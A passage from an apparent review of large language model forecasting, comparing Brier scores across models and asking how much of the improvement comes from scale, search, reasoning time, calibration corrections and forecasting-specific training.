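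In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), DeepSeek forecast whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed, and answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of them. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 it would have got by forecasting the average completion rate for every trial. Platt scaling fitted to its forecasts lowered the score to 0.148. Multiplying DeepSeek's log odds by √3 would not have helped, because most of its forecasts were already at 0% or 100%.

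Some newer systems hardly need the correction. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a forecaster built on Gemini 3.1 Pro that searches step by step and updates a written summary of the evidence. On 400 ForecastBench questions, its Brier Index was 69.4 both before and after ordinary Platt scaling. Gemini may be better calibrated than o3, but the system also combines its runs differently. It averages their log odds, which weakens extreme forecasts less than averaging probabilities does.

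### How much of the gain comes from scale

The cleanest evidence about size comes from Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*. They gave six models questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no search and no prices, and compared each model with a forecaster that always gives the overall share of events that happened:

| Model | Brier score | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|
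| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | 0.216 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.216 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.216 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.216 |

The larger Qwen model's score was better by 0.024, about as much as the best models on ForecastBench improved in a year and a half. The constant forecast's score equals the uncertainty of the events, so the smaller model's miscalibration must have exceeded its resolution by about 0.018. The larger model's resolution was slightly greater than its miscalibration. These totals don't show how much of the gain came from better calibration and how much from better information.

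Claude models did not forecast significantly better if they were newer or from the more expensive Opus line, and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1. Some of the events had probably happened before the newer models' training data ended, which should have helped those models. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of these models, so this result is little evidence about the effect of parameter count. But it shows that a generally more capable model isn't necessarily a better forecaster when it has no access to news.

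When models can search, their general strength also doesn't reliably predict how well they forecast. Alur and colleagues tested several models in the same system on harder questions from an active prediction market. Qwen-32B scored 0.140 (lower is better), about the same as GPT-5 at 0.141 and slightly better than GPT-4o at 0.149. The reasoning model o3 scored 0.124.

Murphy's experiments allow a rough comparison between the model and the rest of the system. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with one of two weaker models lowered the Brier Index by 2.3 or 3.0 points. Removing search lowered it by 4.6 points, and removing the running summary of the evidence lowered it by 3.0. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, estimates that a good system around a model improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models themselves.

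Models have also improved without tools or market prices. On the ForecastBench board that allows neither, the best scores on market questions were improving by 0.036 a year in October 2025, more than twice the rate for all questions on the main board. Larger models may have contributed to that, but so may better data and post-training. Spending more computing time on each answer also helped. Metaculus compared eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering, and the bot that reasoned more did better in every pair. With GPT-5.1, it scored 11.3, compared with 4.6 for the other bot.

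*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the forecasting group Vaticinus Research, is less favourable. It found that the information leading models add to the market price stayed near zero from 2024 to 2026, while superforecasters added much more in the one round for which their forecasts are public. This fits Dominus's finding that hardly any entry beats the market. If the preprint is right, much of the progress on market questions came from models getting closer to what traders already knew.

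Training for forecasting can outweigh a large difference in size. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Foresight-32B, which its developers trained on the outcomes of past events, had a Brier score of 0.179 on Metaculus questions kept out of its training. Qwen3-235B, a general model with about seven times as many parameters, scored 0.211. Murphy describes another project, OpenForecaster, in which models with 8 billion parameters matched general models with more than 120 billion. Its developers rewarded the models for both accuracy and a good Brier score, much as Damani and colleagues did for factual questions. Both results come from past events, whose outcomes may have leaked to the models. Even so, they suggest that scale explains only part of the improvement in forecasts, and there is little evidence that it explains much of the improvement in calibration.
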